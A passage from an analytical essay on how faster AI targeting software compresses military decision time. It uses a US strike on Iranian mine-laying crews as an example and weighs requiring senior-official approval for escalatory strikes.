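Lower-ranking officers have much less time. The Iranian mine-laying crews that US forces struck on 30 August would have been gone once they fired, and the heaviest exchange in weeks followed two days later. Nobody has reported that AI found those crews or that the strike caused the later exchange, but the strike was the kind of small, quick decision that faster software will make more common. A government can require a senior official to approve any strike that might widen a war, however fast the software finds the target. Under that rule, some launchers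 will fire before the official answers, and the defenders will need interceptors for those missiles.
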